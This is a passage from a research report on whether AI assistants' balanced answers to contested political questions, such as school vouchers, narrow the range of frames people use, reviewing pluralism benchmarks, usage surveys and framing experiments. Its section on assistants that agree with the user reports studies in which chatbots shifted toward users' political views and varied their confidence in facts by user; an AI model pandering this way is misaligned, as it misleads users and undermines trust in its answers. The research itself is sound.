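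A user who asks one question gets the model's default answer. In the diverse condition, the model wrote all its essays in one reply, so it could avoid repeating an earlier one. When nine people ask about vouchers in separate conversations, the model writes each answer without seeing the others.

On questions with two clear sides, asking the models for variety also lowered the share of essays supporting the proposition from 56.1 to 49.6 percent, almost exactly the human writers' 49.7 percent. The essays still missed about half of the human writers' arguments.

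### How many people find their view in an answer

An audit published in *Environmental Research Letters* in 2025 illustrates narrow framing in ordinary answers from early chatbots. Hamish van der Ven and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude Instant and Claude 2 14 questions about each of nine environmental problems, including climate change, soil erosion and plastic in the sea. Three researchers separately put every question to each chatbot, which produced 1,512 answers.

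According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), the chatbots tended to propose cautious remedies, such as public education, and to avoid any that would upset the economic or political order. Their answers gave governments most of the responsibility for solving the problems and left out investors' part in causing them. The newer chatbots were as biased as the older ones. In Entman's terms, the answers were narrow about causes and remedies.

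The researchers coded the answers against a list of biases from earlier studies, so the audit doesn't show how the answers compare with what the public thinks. Van der Ven argues in *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* that part of the danger is that uncritical users will back measures that don't work. This concern is as much about the quality of the advice as its variety. The four chatbots tested are also long out of date.

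An AI answer has full Overton pluralism if it includes every position in the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as reasonable. To find out which views an answer leaves out, auditors have to establish which views people hold. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* by surveying 1,208 people, recruited to match the American population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant received three questions from a set of 60. For each question, they wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants.

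The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's members give it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how well it represents them. Coverage is the fraction of viewpoints that the answer covers. On gun control, the participants fell into six groups. An answer that covered only the group that wanted stricter laws (61 percent of participants) and a mixed group (5 percent) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its number of supporters would raise the score to 0.66.

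The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average. They did worse on the 15 political questions in the set, scoring between 0.22 and 0.36. By this measure, people of most viewpoints did not feel that a given answer represented them.

Some of these low scores must come from the strictness of the test. A model whose answers pleased only the largest group on every question would score 0.52 on the weighted measure, and seven of the eight models scored below that. It is hard to believe that their answers usually left out the most common opinion in the country. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a viewpoint often disagree about whether an answer represents it, which makes an average of 4 hard to reach. A voter who finds her opinion in an answer may still rate the answer 3 because her opinion came last or sounded half-hearted.

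The study also provides some evidence against the first premise. When the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models' answers covered it, the score rose from an average of 0.39 to 0.69. Pooling the answers would have added nothing if they had all satisfied the same groups, so users of different assistants may well see different views.

But each question had only about 60 participants, and the largest group usually contained about half of them, so a typical smaller group had about six members. Pooling eight answers gave such a group eight chances to reach an average of 4, which would have raised the score a little even if the answers had been nearly identical.

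These groups also give a rough idea of how varied ordinary opinion is. The scores imply about six viewpoints on a typical question, with the largest held by 52 percent of people. If the other five were equal in size, the effective number would be about 3.1. That is much closer to a population dominated by one frame than to one with ten equally common frames, so a template would have less variety to remove. This estimate is probably too low for frames, though, because people who vote the same way can have different reasons. For example, the rural parent and the home-schooling family would probably both have been in a group that opposes vouchers.

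*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller units. Its framework, PluralEval, splits the comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into single opinions, groups matching ones, and checks how many of the resulting claims a model's answer expresses. This is closer to counting considerations, and it doesn't depend on how satisfied anyone feels. The conference's peer reviewers asked for evidence that higher scores match people's own sense of pluralism, and one pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

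An assistant may mention many considerations but still frame a debate in only a few ways. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares human and AI book reviews, measuring topics separately from the perspectives that combine them. When a Gemini model wrote in the voices of different people, its reviews mentioned 98 percent of the topics that human reviewers had raised. Coverage of perspectives was considerably lower across all the models tested. Similarly, an assistant might mention distance, cost and rural schools in its answers about school vouchers without ever describing vouchers as a subsidy for the suburbs.

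### What readers and automatic graders reward

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report some evidence that neutral answers tend to cover fewer views. They compared their coverage scores with Model Slant, an earlier dataset in which people judged whether answers favored Democrats or Republicans. Models with wider coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. If this pattern holds, companies that train for neutrality would narrow their answers without meaning to.

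That correlation is based on only seven models and 15 questions. With so few models, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance more than a third of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini may account for much of the pattern, because it had the widest coverage on these questions and was among the most slanted models. On the 45 less political questions, it had the lowest weighted score. A trade-off between coverage and neutrality is plausible, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone, but there is too little data to tell whether one exists.

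Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality by how many people on each side approve of an answer. Suppose one answer on vouchers wins approval from 80 percent of supporters and 40 percent of opponents, a second wins 60 percent of each, and a third wins 66 and 65 percent. The second is ruled out because the third does better with both sides. Of the remaining two, the third has the smaller gap in approval, so it is the most neutral. Stray and colleagues call this the point of maximum equal approval.

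The study tested the idea on 20 American issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Five models gave their usual answers to questions based on real Reddit posts. GPT 5.4 also wrote answers that argued for only one side, and balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their positions on four of the issues and rated one answer about each.

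The balanced format reached maximum equal approval more often than any other. The two sides' approval of it differed by less than 5 percent on average, and people's approval of it was less than 10 percent lower than their approval of an answer that took their side. Liberals approved of the models' usual answers more than conservatives did, except for Grok's.

These results are encouraging for the companies' approach. Participants also rated whether the answer included their own view and whether it summarized the issue. Those ratings correlated with approval, so there is little sign that most readers felt left out. Stray and colleagues also defend a shared format on democratic grounds, preferring one source that everyone trusts to several that each serve a hostile camp. Dryzek and Niemeyer similarly hope that opponents can agree on which views are legitimate.

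The format that did best is almost exactly the balanced-perspective template. Stray and colleagues sorted participants by a single question on each issue, meant to capture the main disagreement, so an average for "opponents" can hide people who oppose a policy for unusual reasons. The mother of the disabled boy, for example, could approve of an answer that left out her concern. Each participant saw only one answer on an issue, so nobody could have noticed whether the answers repeated one another.

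Stray and colleagues also criticize coverage as a goal. Adding views to an answer can only raise its coverage score, even if one group's view puts another group off and the answer becomes too long to read. This is a good objection to very long answers, but by the same reasoning, a company aiming for approval would have reason to keep its answers to two short paragraphs.

Automatic graders may push models in the same direction. Developers often train models using other models that predict which answers people will prefer. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two of this kind, on 102 debates that contained both common and unique arguments. All six favored essays with common arguments, which won in 59 to 75 percent of debates, depending on the evaluator and on whether people or models had written the essays. Only one of these comparisons, for a grader of creative writing,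 was not statistically significant.

The evaluators' modest preference for common arguments could make rare arguments rarer if it were repeated over many rounds of training. Kim and colleagues did not train a model to test this. They also caution that a distinctive argument isn't necessarily a better one, and the evaluators may favor common arguments partly because good arguments become common.

### Why wider answers can still be the same answer

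Coverage is the share of people's viewpoints that appears in an answer or set of answers. Variety across answers is how much the answers differ between users, occasions or models. An assistant's answers can have high coverage and low variety, or low coverage and high variety.

Take the previous section's model with ten equally common frames, in which a share *p* of people take their frame from the answer and choose evenly among those it contains. If the answer always contains the same *k* frames, the effective number is

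N = 1 / (0.1 + *p*²(1/*k* − 0.1))

If the assistant instead picks frames at random for each user, every frame gains as many people as it loses, and N stays at 10.

| What users receive | Coverage of one answer | Coverage of all answers together | Variety across answers | Effective number of frames at *p* = 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same three frames | 0.3 | 0.3 | None | 6.3 |
| The same six frames | 0.6 | 0.6 | None | 8.6 |
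| All ten frames | 1.0 | 1.0 | None | 10.0 |
| Three frames picked at random for each user | 0.3 | 1.0 | High | 10.0 |

Wide coverage protects against convergence, even if everyone reads the same words. In this model, giving everyone all ten frames preserves as much variety as giving each person a different three, and each reader learns more.

That depends on readers choosing evenly from a list of ten, which they may not do. Suppose half of those who take a frame from the answer take the first one listed, and the rest spread over the other nine. The effective number of frames falls to 6.9, close to the result for an answer with three frames. A long answer that lists its frames in the same order for everyone could therefore have almost the same effect as a short one.

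In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three kinds of pluralism, using the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. Suppose half of its residents want to expand them broadly, 30 percent want to expand them with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep cars' present access. An answer with Overton pluralism presents all three positions. A model with distributional pluralism gives each position as often as residents hold it, so a single answer may present only one. A model with steerable pluralism follows a specified perspective, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a model can achieve one kind of pluralism and fail at the others, and that producing many different answers does not count as success if nobody holds the views in them.

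Most training for pluralism that resembles a balanced answer aims at the first goal. In Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring system grades each of them, and training moves the model towards those that beat the group's average. The score has three parts:

- Coverage is the share of a reference list of perspectives that the answer matches.
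- Uniqueness is the share of the answer's own perspectives that are distinct from one another.
- Format includes a small reward for lines that begin "In the perspective of", followed by a name and an explanation.

After this training, a small model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 46.7 on matching the reference perspectives, compared with 27.2 when the researchers simply asked the same model for several perspectives. But the scoring system compares every answer with the same list, so the best possible answer is the same for every user. The second part of the score, which Fu and colleagues call "group perspective uniqueness", compares perspectives only within a single answer. A separate term discourages the model from moving too far from its original behavior, which may preserve some variation between answers, but no part of the score rewards that variation.

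An answer's score also depends on the reference list. Fu and colleagues built theirs from a dataset of perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed, and used language models to add more where a situation had fewer than five. If no model generated a perspective about disabled pupils' legal rights, an answer about school vouchers could score perfectly without mentioning them.

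*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, August 2026) presents a framework for comparing answers with one another. It places many model outputs and many human responses to the same prompt on a map where texts with similar meanings lie close together. A human response counts as reached if at least one model output lands near it. The researchers also check how many of the model's outputs fall near at least one human response, so that a model can't score well by writing nonsense.

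They then put a second group of human responses, the same size as the model's set, through the same test. This gives the kind of benchmark that the comparison in *Argument Collapse* lacks. In tests that included thinking of unusual uses for objects and writing Harry Potter fan fiction, the second human group covered about 89 percent of the first group's responses. Five open models covered between 35 and 47 percent on average, depending on the task, although about 95 percent of their outputs fell within the human range. The models were especially likely to miss unusual responses. For example, the fan fiction passages missed by the best-performing model on that task were more likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter books or to be written in fragments.

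Making the models choose words more randomly raised their coverage, from 21 to 50 percent on the object task, but more of their outputs fell outside the human range. Combining several models also raised coverage, but each additional model added less, and together they still covered fewer responses than the human group did. This suggests that people using different assistants would not restore all the variety that one assistant leaves out. However, the models were fairly small and none of the tasks was political, so we can't infer from Yang and colleagues' figures how varied AI answers about vouchers are.

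Matching the public's distribution would also be a strange goal for a political assistant if it meant telling half of its users to support vouchers and half to oppose them. A company could instead apply the idea to frames, so that every answer treated both sides fairly but different users read about different considerations. Choosing frames in proportion to how many people hold them would keep a debate about as varied as before, while choosing them evenly would give rare frames more attention than they get now.

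Some users would reasonably object that an assistant had told their neighbor something important about vouchers but had not told them. The company would also lose some of the predictability that OpenAI wants from its rules. A short answer could reduce the first problem by giving everyone the most important facts and varying only the considerations that follow.

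## How many people get the same answer

The second premise is that the answers reach many people. Testing it requires evidence of how many people ask AI systems about contested issues, and of how similar the answers are in content when people differ in their politics, their country or how they word the question.

### People who ask about politics

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, reports that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily, but only 13 percent used them to get news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports similar results worldwide, with 10 percent of people using chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and 1 percent calling AI their main source. Press Gazette reports that news use of chatbots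 is not rising in Britain or the United States.

These figures could miss some of the relevant questions, because someone who asks whether vouchers work may not think of the answer as news. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked 1,000 American adults about using chatbots to learn about politics. Twenty-three percent did so to learn more about a current issue, 24 percent to check a claim they had come across, and 8 percent to win an argument. Fifty-six percent never used chatbots to learn about politics.

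That leaves 44 percent who do so at least occasionally, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that only about half of adults use chatbots for anything. The wording may have inflated the number, because Verasight asked people why they used chatbots this way and offered "never" as one of the replies. Some people may have ticked a reason for something they had done once. Other questions produce lower figures. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May poll of registered voters in which 15 percent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates.

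People who use chatbots for news are also unusually political. The Reuters Institute finds that 16 percent of people who are very left-wing, 15 percent of those who are very right-wing, and 19 percent of those extremely interested in news use chatbots for news weekly. In the May poll, only 9 percent of undecided voters expected to ask a chatbot about candidates. Chatbots may therefore reach relatively few of the people who have no settled view, and many who already have an opinion about what is at stake.

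### What people type

Conversation logs show how people use AI without relying on their memory. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used language models to classify users' messages in 4.30 million conversations from three public datasets. Zu found political content in 3.9 percent of the conversations, using a broad definition that includes asking how a benefit works or drafting a complaint to a government agency.

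The share was 3.3 percent in WildChat, which comes from a free ChatGPT service whose users agreed to have their conversations released. It was 18.7 percent among conversations that people chose to share by public link, probably because people are more likely to share a conversation about an election than one about a spreadsheet. These users are not a fair sample of the public. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users are especially dominant in WildChat.

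*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports a much lower share, using data Anthropic released on conversations in April and May 2026. Politics and public record made up about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude, ranking 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. The figure is low partly because the dataset counts only a conversation's main subject and treats geopolitics as a separate topic. People also use Claude a lot for work and homework.

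A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of users. Zu cites OpenAI's figures for July 2025, when ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users who sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If those 26 messages make up ten conversations a week, the average user would have about three political conversations a year at Claude's rate and about twenty at the rate in Zu's data, though few of them would be about vouchers.

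Many of these conversations would not need a balanced answer either. Zu finds that people mostly ask for information, drafts and help with documents, and that only a small minority state an opinion. Nearly half of the political conversations with Claude ended in an explanation, more than a fifth in an analysis or summary, and 3 percent in advice. Some of those explanations would have set out both sides of a dispute, but others would have covered how to register to vote.

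Elections bring more people to the same questions at the same time. In eight states with primaries in May, the political share of Claude conversations rose by about 20 percent relative to 22 states that voted later. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity rose from under 0.5 percent of Claude's use to just over 1 percent shortly before the 2024 American election. If a state held a referendum on vouchers, many voters might read the same answer within a few weeks, including some who had never thought about the issue.

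### Summaries above search results

AI summaries in search probably reach more people than political conversations with chatbots do. In Pew's February survey, 60 percent of American adults said they read these summaries, and another 10 percent were unsure whether they had. Most of those searches were probably not about politics. But in the May poll, 62 percent of voters said they were likely to use Google to learn about candidates, four times the share who named a chatbot.

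*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* says it is unclear what share of political searches return an AI summary. The Reuters Institute notes that Google withholds summaries from searches for breaking news but shows them for searches about the background to the news. Background searches matter most here because people use them to find out what a dispute is about.

A search query also gives a system less to adapt to than a long conversation does, so people may be most likely to read the same account in summaries. This is only a guess, because the surveys recorded whether people read summaries but not what the summaries contained.

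### Assistants that agree with the user

The best reason to doubt that everyone gets the same answer is that a chatbot can adapt its answer to the user. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok by having another language model play the user. It played five political characters, from a populist right-winger to an anti-establishment progressive, each in a sympathetic, a curious and a confrontational tone. The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times.

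The simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. They were told to change the chatbot's mind. They ended a conversation with one code word if they thought they had succeeded and another if they thought they never would.

According to the abstract of the preprint *AI Pandering*, the chatbots converged toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user. When simulated users asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT flatly denied it in about 60 to 70 percent of its answers to the most conservative user and more than 85 percent of its answers to the centrist and liberal ones. Its answers on whether vaccines do more harm than good hardly varied.

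The chatbots also adapted their reading lists to each character's politics. About two-thirds of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell went to the most right-wing character. People with different politics who followed such recommendations would then encounter different arguments, even if they had started with the same answer.

If assistants did this in most conversations, Democrats and Republicans would get different accounts of immigration. That might harm democracy in other ways, but it would be the opposite of framing convergence. La Banca (2026) reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil also found that models tended to mirror a user's political views when told what those views were.

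The 60 to 90 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary use. Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates a ceiling because their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. Those users also argued a case for many turns, while most political conversations in WildChat are short, often one question and one reply. Someone who asks for the arguments about vouchers gives the assistant little to agree with.

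The simulated user also decided whether the chatbot had agreed, so the result depends partly on how easily each character was satisfied. For four of the five characters, the confrontational version reported agreement least often. Yet Bisbee and colleagues describe the confrontational tone as producing the strongest pandering, apparently based on their other measures. The ChatGPT model in the audit, GPT-4o, is now old, and under OpenAI's current rules, its models should not guess which political perspective a user would like.

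Bisbee and colleagues examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat to see whether real users get similar treatment. They compiled 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored each side of a conversation from −1 for purely liberal terms to +1 for purely conservative ones. When a user's score was one point higher, the chatbot's was about 0.32 higher on average. The relationship held within topics, and it was somewhat stronger when they compared different conversations by the same user.

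This is useful evidence because the choice between "estate tax" and "death tax" is partly a choice of frame. But some of the effect may come from replies staying on the subject. A reply to a question about voter fraud will naturally contain the words "voter fraud", even if it says such fraud is rare.

### The same reasons with a different verdict

An assistant could also agree with everyone while giving everyone the same considerations. It might tell a supporter of school vouchers that she is right about parental choice, but that the loss of money to public schools is a fair worry. It might then tell an opponent that he is right about the money, but that parental choice matters to many families. Both would report that the assistant had agreed with them, yet they would have read the same two considerations and nothing about disabled pupils' legal rights.

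The audit can't show how often this happens, because Bisbee and colleagues did not count the considerations in each reply. They recorded the code words, the similarity in meaning between the two sides' messages, the chatbot's confidence in certain facts, its recommendations, and behaviors such as avoiding disagreement or encouraging action. The replies became slightly more similar to the users' messages as conversations went on. The chatbots might have been taking up the users' own reasons, but a reply that restates a point to rebut it would also score as similar.

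The characters' politics don't reliably predict how they frame immigration. The populist right-winger believed that mass immigration mainly benefits corporations and political elites, while the anti-establishment progressive believed that political and corporate systems exploit immigrants. A chatbot that agreed with both would give people at opposite ends of politics a frame about corporate power.

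A user's first message probably matters a great deal. If the rural parent complains that vouchers are a subsidy for the suburbs, an agreeable assistant will discuss the suburbs and may leave her more confident in her own framing. If she only asks whether vouchers are a good idea, nothing prompts it to mention the suburbs. Judging from the logs, the second kind of conversation seems much more common, so the default answer still matters for most users.

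### Country, product and chance

Answers differ most obviously between countries. In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, Zhang (2025) put the same questions to three Chinese chatbots and to ChatGPT and Claude. When asked about differing views of the events of June 1989, Doubao and Ernie refused to answer, and DeepSeek praised the Communist Party's development goals. ChatGPT described the official Chinese account, foreign condemnation and the gap in awareness between generations. Claude sorted the views into those of the government, protesters, ordinary citizens, scholars and Chinese people abroad.

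No single template covers both China and the West, so any convergence would be more likely within countries than across the world. Zhang's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the companies and the laws they work under also differ. It therefore doesn't show whether an American who asks the same assistant about vouchers in Spanish and then in English would get the same considerations.

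Within a country, whether someone gets a balanced answer can depend on which product they use. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, a *Washington Post* test found that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both political perspectives in 93 percent of cases, while GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent. Far more Americans use ChatGPT than Gemini, so if these results are typical, fewer people get the standard balanced answer than expected from the companies' rules. One-sided answers could still make people's framing converge if they all used the same arguments, but that framing would also be slanted.

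Wording also affects the answers people get. An MIT study of 16 million answers about elections concluded that models can be sensitive to steering by the user (Fortune, 2025). Sarah Cen, one of the researchers, suggests that developers avoid personalized political answers and start with a "fairly generic answer" that the user can then shape through conversation. This is sensible advice if the danger is an assistant that tells people what they want to hear, but following it would also give more people the same opening account of a dispute.

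Memory could affect answers more than wording does. Some assistants store facts about a user and use them in later conversations, so one that remembers a mother's son is disabled might mention his legal rights when she asks about vouchers. This would restore some of the variety that a default answer leaves out, and the assistant would not have to guess her politics. Bisbee and colleagues studied what chatbots inferred during a conversation, not facts stored from earlier ones, so their audit does not rule this out.

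Even the same person asking the same question twice may get different answers, because models choose their words partly at random. The best-known test of this, now mainly of historical interest, is *Stochastic lies*, in which researchers asked Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat 28 questions about the war in Ukraine, four times each, in October 2023. A chatbot's agreement with an expert baseline could change from one attempt to another in more than half of cases. Estimates of the number of Russian soldiers killed ranged from 34,000 to 300,000.

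Those chatbots were much less reliable than current ones, and the researchers checked whether answers were accurate and whether they debunked false claims. An assistant can give four different wrong casualty figures while describing the dispute the same way each time. The study of persuasive essays in the previous section asked newer models the same question repeatedly, but its main comparison used one typical answer from each model. It is therefore still uncertain how much the considerations in a current balanced answer vary from one attempt to the next.

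### A range for the share reached

No survey or log study counts how many people have read an AI-written account of a particular issue. Estimating a rough range for American adults over a year requires combining the survey figures with assumptions about how people spread their questions across issues.

| What people read | Plausible share of American adults in a year | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's answer on any contested issue | 15 to 45 percent | The May voter poll at the low end, Verasight at the high end |
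| An AI answer or search summary on one leading issue, such as immigration | 10 to 40 percent | The row above, plus the 60 percent who read search summaries on any subject |
| An AI answer or search summary on one lesser issue, such as vouchers | 2 to 10 percent | An assumption that most people ask about only a few issues |

The upper figure for a leading issue assumes that about two-thirds of people who read search summaries see one on that issue. The true figure could be lower if Google rarely shows summaries for such searches, or higher during an election campaign. For vouchers, a state referendum could raise the figure well above 10 percent among that state's voters.

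All three rows count people who read some AI account, so the share who read the same one must be smaller. If half of those reached on immigration got essentially the same considerations, which is a guess, they would make up 5 to 20 percent of adults. Even if all of them took a leading frame from a three-frame template and kept it, the effective number of frames in the earlier model with ten equally common frames would fall only to between 9.9 and 9.1. AI companies could measure the actual share by counting how many users ask about an issue and comparing the considerations in the answers they receive.

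## Experiments in which people read both sides

The third premise is that reading an AI answer shapes what people think an issue is about. One of the best-known findings from framing experiments seems to count against it. When people read strong frames from both sides together, the effects on their opinions tend to cancel. A balanced answer presents both sides by design, so it might seem to have little effect on anyone.

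### Opposing frames and opinion

Many early framing experiments showed each participant a single frame. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) objected that people usually hear more than one, because political opponents answer one another. They tested what difference this makes with experiments inside public opinion surveys. In one, they asked about government spending on the poor. Some people heard that the spending would help poor people get ahead, others that it might mean higher taxes, and others both. In another, they asked whether an extremist group should be free to hold a rally, and framed the question as one of free speech, public safety or both.

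People who heard one frame moved toward the side it favored, while those who heard both tended to take the side that fitted their general political principles. Sniderman and Theriault saw this as good news for democracy because it suggests that open argument helps citizens work out which policy matches what they already believe.

Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, also varied how strong the arguments were, as rated beforehand by a separate group of people. The participants were adults and college students, and the issues were a plan to manage urban growth and, again, an extremist group's right to hold a rally. On urban growth, the strong arguments were that the plan would protect open space and that it would have economic costs. One weak argument for the plan was that it would build a sense of community, and one against it was that voters lacked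 the competence to decide the matter.

Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly offset each other, so opinion ended up near that of people who had read neither. A strong frame usually influenced opinion more than a weak one, and repeating the weak one made little difference. In some cases, people who read both moved further toward the strong frame's position than people who read only the strong one.

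An assistant could therefore give each side two sentences and still favor one by setting its best argument against the other's worst. A grader that checks only for equal coverage would miss this. But an assistant that avoids this by choosing each side's strongest arguments will probably choose familiar ones, since people more easily recognize the strength of an argument they have met before. Suburban residents, for example, might well rate the rural parent's complaint about a subsidy for the suburbs as weak.

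The wider literature shows similar results for opinion. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized average effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behavior. The effects were small in studies where frames competed, which Amsalem and Zoizner consider more realistic.

Researchers usually express such effects in standard deviations, which measure how much opinions vary. By a common convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.2 is a small one. If opinions follow a bell curve, a medium effect means the average person who saw a frame is more favorable to its side than 69 percent of those who did not. For a small effect the figure is 58 percent, and for no effect it is 50 percent.

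Frames may sway opinion even less on an issue that people have argued about for months. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters who saw frames or cues from the parties relied on their existing partisan attachments, whichever side the frame or cue favored.

Many of those voters had probably heard the arguments already. In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012), James Druckman and Thomas Leeper argue that if the comparison group met a frame before the experiment, showing it to everyone else may change little, even though it had a large effect when people first heard it. The same problem could affect research on AI. Once most people have read an assistant's standard account of vouchers, an experimenter who shows it to half of a sample may find no effect, because the other half will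 already have the same frame.

### What an average leaves out

The average opinion can stay the same even when individual opinions change. Suppose five supporters and five opponents of vouchers read both sides, and each becomes one point firmer on a seven-point scale. The average stays the same, but the two groups are now two points further apart. Sniderman and Theriault's result could involve this kind of movement, since people who sort themselves by principle move in different directions.

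These studies also mainly measured the direction of opinion, so they could have missed a change in the content of people's thoughts. In *Making Sense of Issues Through Media Frames* (2006), Adam Berinsky and Donald Kinder looked for this kind of change directly. They gave people news that presented the Kosovo crisis either as a humanitarian disaster or as a risk to Americans, then examined what people remembered and how they grouped the information. The frames affected how people organized the story in their minds and what they thought the United States should do. However, each reader got only one frame, so the experiment could not show what happens when people read both.

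### The school voucher experiment

In *Values, Framing, and Citizens' Thoughts about Policy Issues* (2005), Paul Brewer and Kimberly Gross gave each of 165 students one of four versions of an article about school vouchers. One version presented vouchers as a way to make education more equal, another presented them as making it less equal, a third contained both frames, and the fourth contained neither. The students then wrote their thoughts about vouchers in their own words, in up to four boxes.

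Students who read either equality frame, or both, were more likely to mention equality than students who read neither. Those who read both also listed fewer thoughts.

The two frames push people toward opposite positions on vouchers, but both present vouchers as a matter of equality. A critic who replies that vouchers harm equality accepts the supporter's definition of the issue and disputes only the conclusion. This kind of counterframe can cancel the original frame's effect on which side people take while reinforcing its effect on what they think the issue is about.

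The weighted-sum model of attitudes from the start of the report shows how this could work. The mother whose son is bullied began at 0.8, from the bullying (+2, weight 0.6) and the long bus ride (−1, weight 0.4). Suppose she reads both equality frames, finds them equally convincing, and gives equality half of the weight. Because the two arguments offset each other, her value for equality is 0. The bullying and the bus ride keep their values but lose half their weight, so her attitude becomes

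(2 × 0.3) + (−1 × 0.2) + (0 × 0.5) = 0.4

She still favors vouchers, though less firmly, and half of her thinking is now about something she had not considered before. An opponent who started at −0.8 would move to −0.4 in the same way, and the average of the two would stay at zero. Reading both sides could therefore pull people toward the middle by diluting their own reasons. Sniderman and Theriault instead observed people moving toward their principles. Which of these happens may depend on whether a reader has a principle that settles the question. The mother may care about equality and still not know which of the two arguments is right.

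### How far the result reaches

The voucher experiment is the closest of these studies to the argument about AI answers, but it was small, with 165 students divided among four versions, or about 41 for each. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 25 to 30 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. When a small experiment detects an effect, the estimate tends to be too large, because smaller estimates would not have reached statistical significance.

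The groups were also small enough that reading both frames could have had a noticeably larger or smaller effect than reading one, even though the results were similar. If about half of each group had mentioned equality, the margin of error on the difference would have been around 22 percentage points. A replication would need about 350 readers per version to detect a rise from 30 to 40 percent in the share who mention equality. A study of that size would have been expensive in 2005 but is modest for an online survey now.

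The use of students probably matters more here than in most framing research. Few of them had children at school, so their thoughts about vouchers were probably loosely held and easy for an article to replace. A mother who has spent years dealing with schools for her disabled son is unlikely to forget his legal rights after reading two paragraphs about equality. Even if the finding holds for most of the public, it may not hold for people with unusual and firmly held concerns.

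The limit of four boxes cannot by itself explain why students wrote fewer thoughts than the comparison group, who had the same four boxes. The students may have combined several points in one box, grown tired after a longer article, or felt that the article had already covered the subject. The limit could, however, have hidden an increase, since someone with six thoughts had room for only four, or forced a reader who wanted to add equality to leave something else out.

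The students also wrote their thoughts soon after reading, so a student given an article about equality might have assumed that the researchers wanted to hear about it. Later experiments address the separate question of how long such effects last.

Brewer and Gross measured what individuals wrote, and framing convergence is a claim about populations. The two are related, and a made-up example shows how. Suppose students who read neither frame write 100 thoughts, spread evenly over ten considerations. The effective number of considerations is 10. Students who read both frames write only 80 thoughts, of which 32 are about equality and the other 48 are spread evenly over the remaining nine considerations. Equality now has a 40 percent share and each of the others has 6.7 percent, so the effective number is

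1 / (0.4² + 9 × 0.067²) = 5

This calculation uses only shares, so the fall from 100 thoughts to 80 doesn't affect it. If the students had written 100 thoughts in the same proportions, the effective number would still have been 5. With fewer thoughts, however, the rarest considerations might disappear from the sample.

### Answers that name several values

Both frames in the voucher experiment appealed to the same value, whereas a typical balanced answer appeals to several. The sample answer on vouchers at the beginning of the report mentions parental choice, poorer children, competition, public funding and religion. If each reader picks up a different item from such a list, the range of frames people use will narrow much less.

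Suppose the article in the made-up example named four considerations instead of one, and those four split 60 percent of the thoughts evenly while the other six split the rest evenly. The effective number would then be about 8.6. It could even rise if most people began with one dominant consideration. So the finding about equality supports the idea that reading both sides can focus attention, but a typical AI answer would probably focus it less than the finding suggests.

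Some evidence suggests that people take up a value even when they reject the argument attached to it. In *Framing, Value Words, and Citizens' Explanations of Their Issue Opinions* (2002), Brewer had people read about gay rights and then explain their opinions. Those who read a frame about equality were more likely to explain their views in terms of equality, and those who read a frame about traditional morality were more likely to use the language of morality. Some people in the morality group used that language to argue against the frame, for example by calling discrimination immoral. They adopted the frame's vocabulary without changing sides, although someone who uses "morality" to mean fairness may not have changed what she thinks the issue is about.

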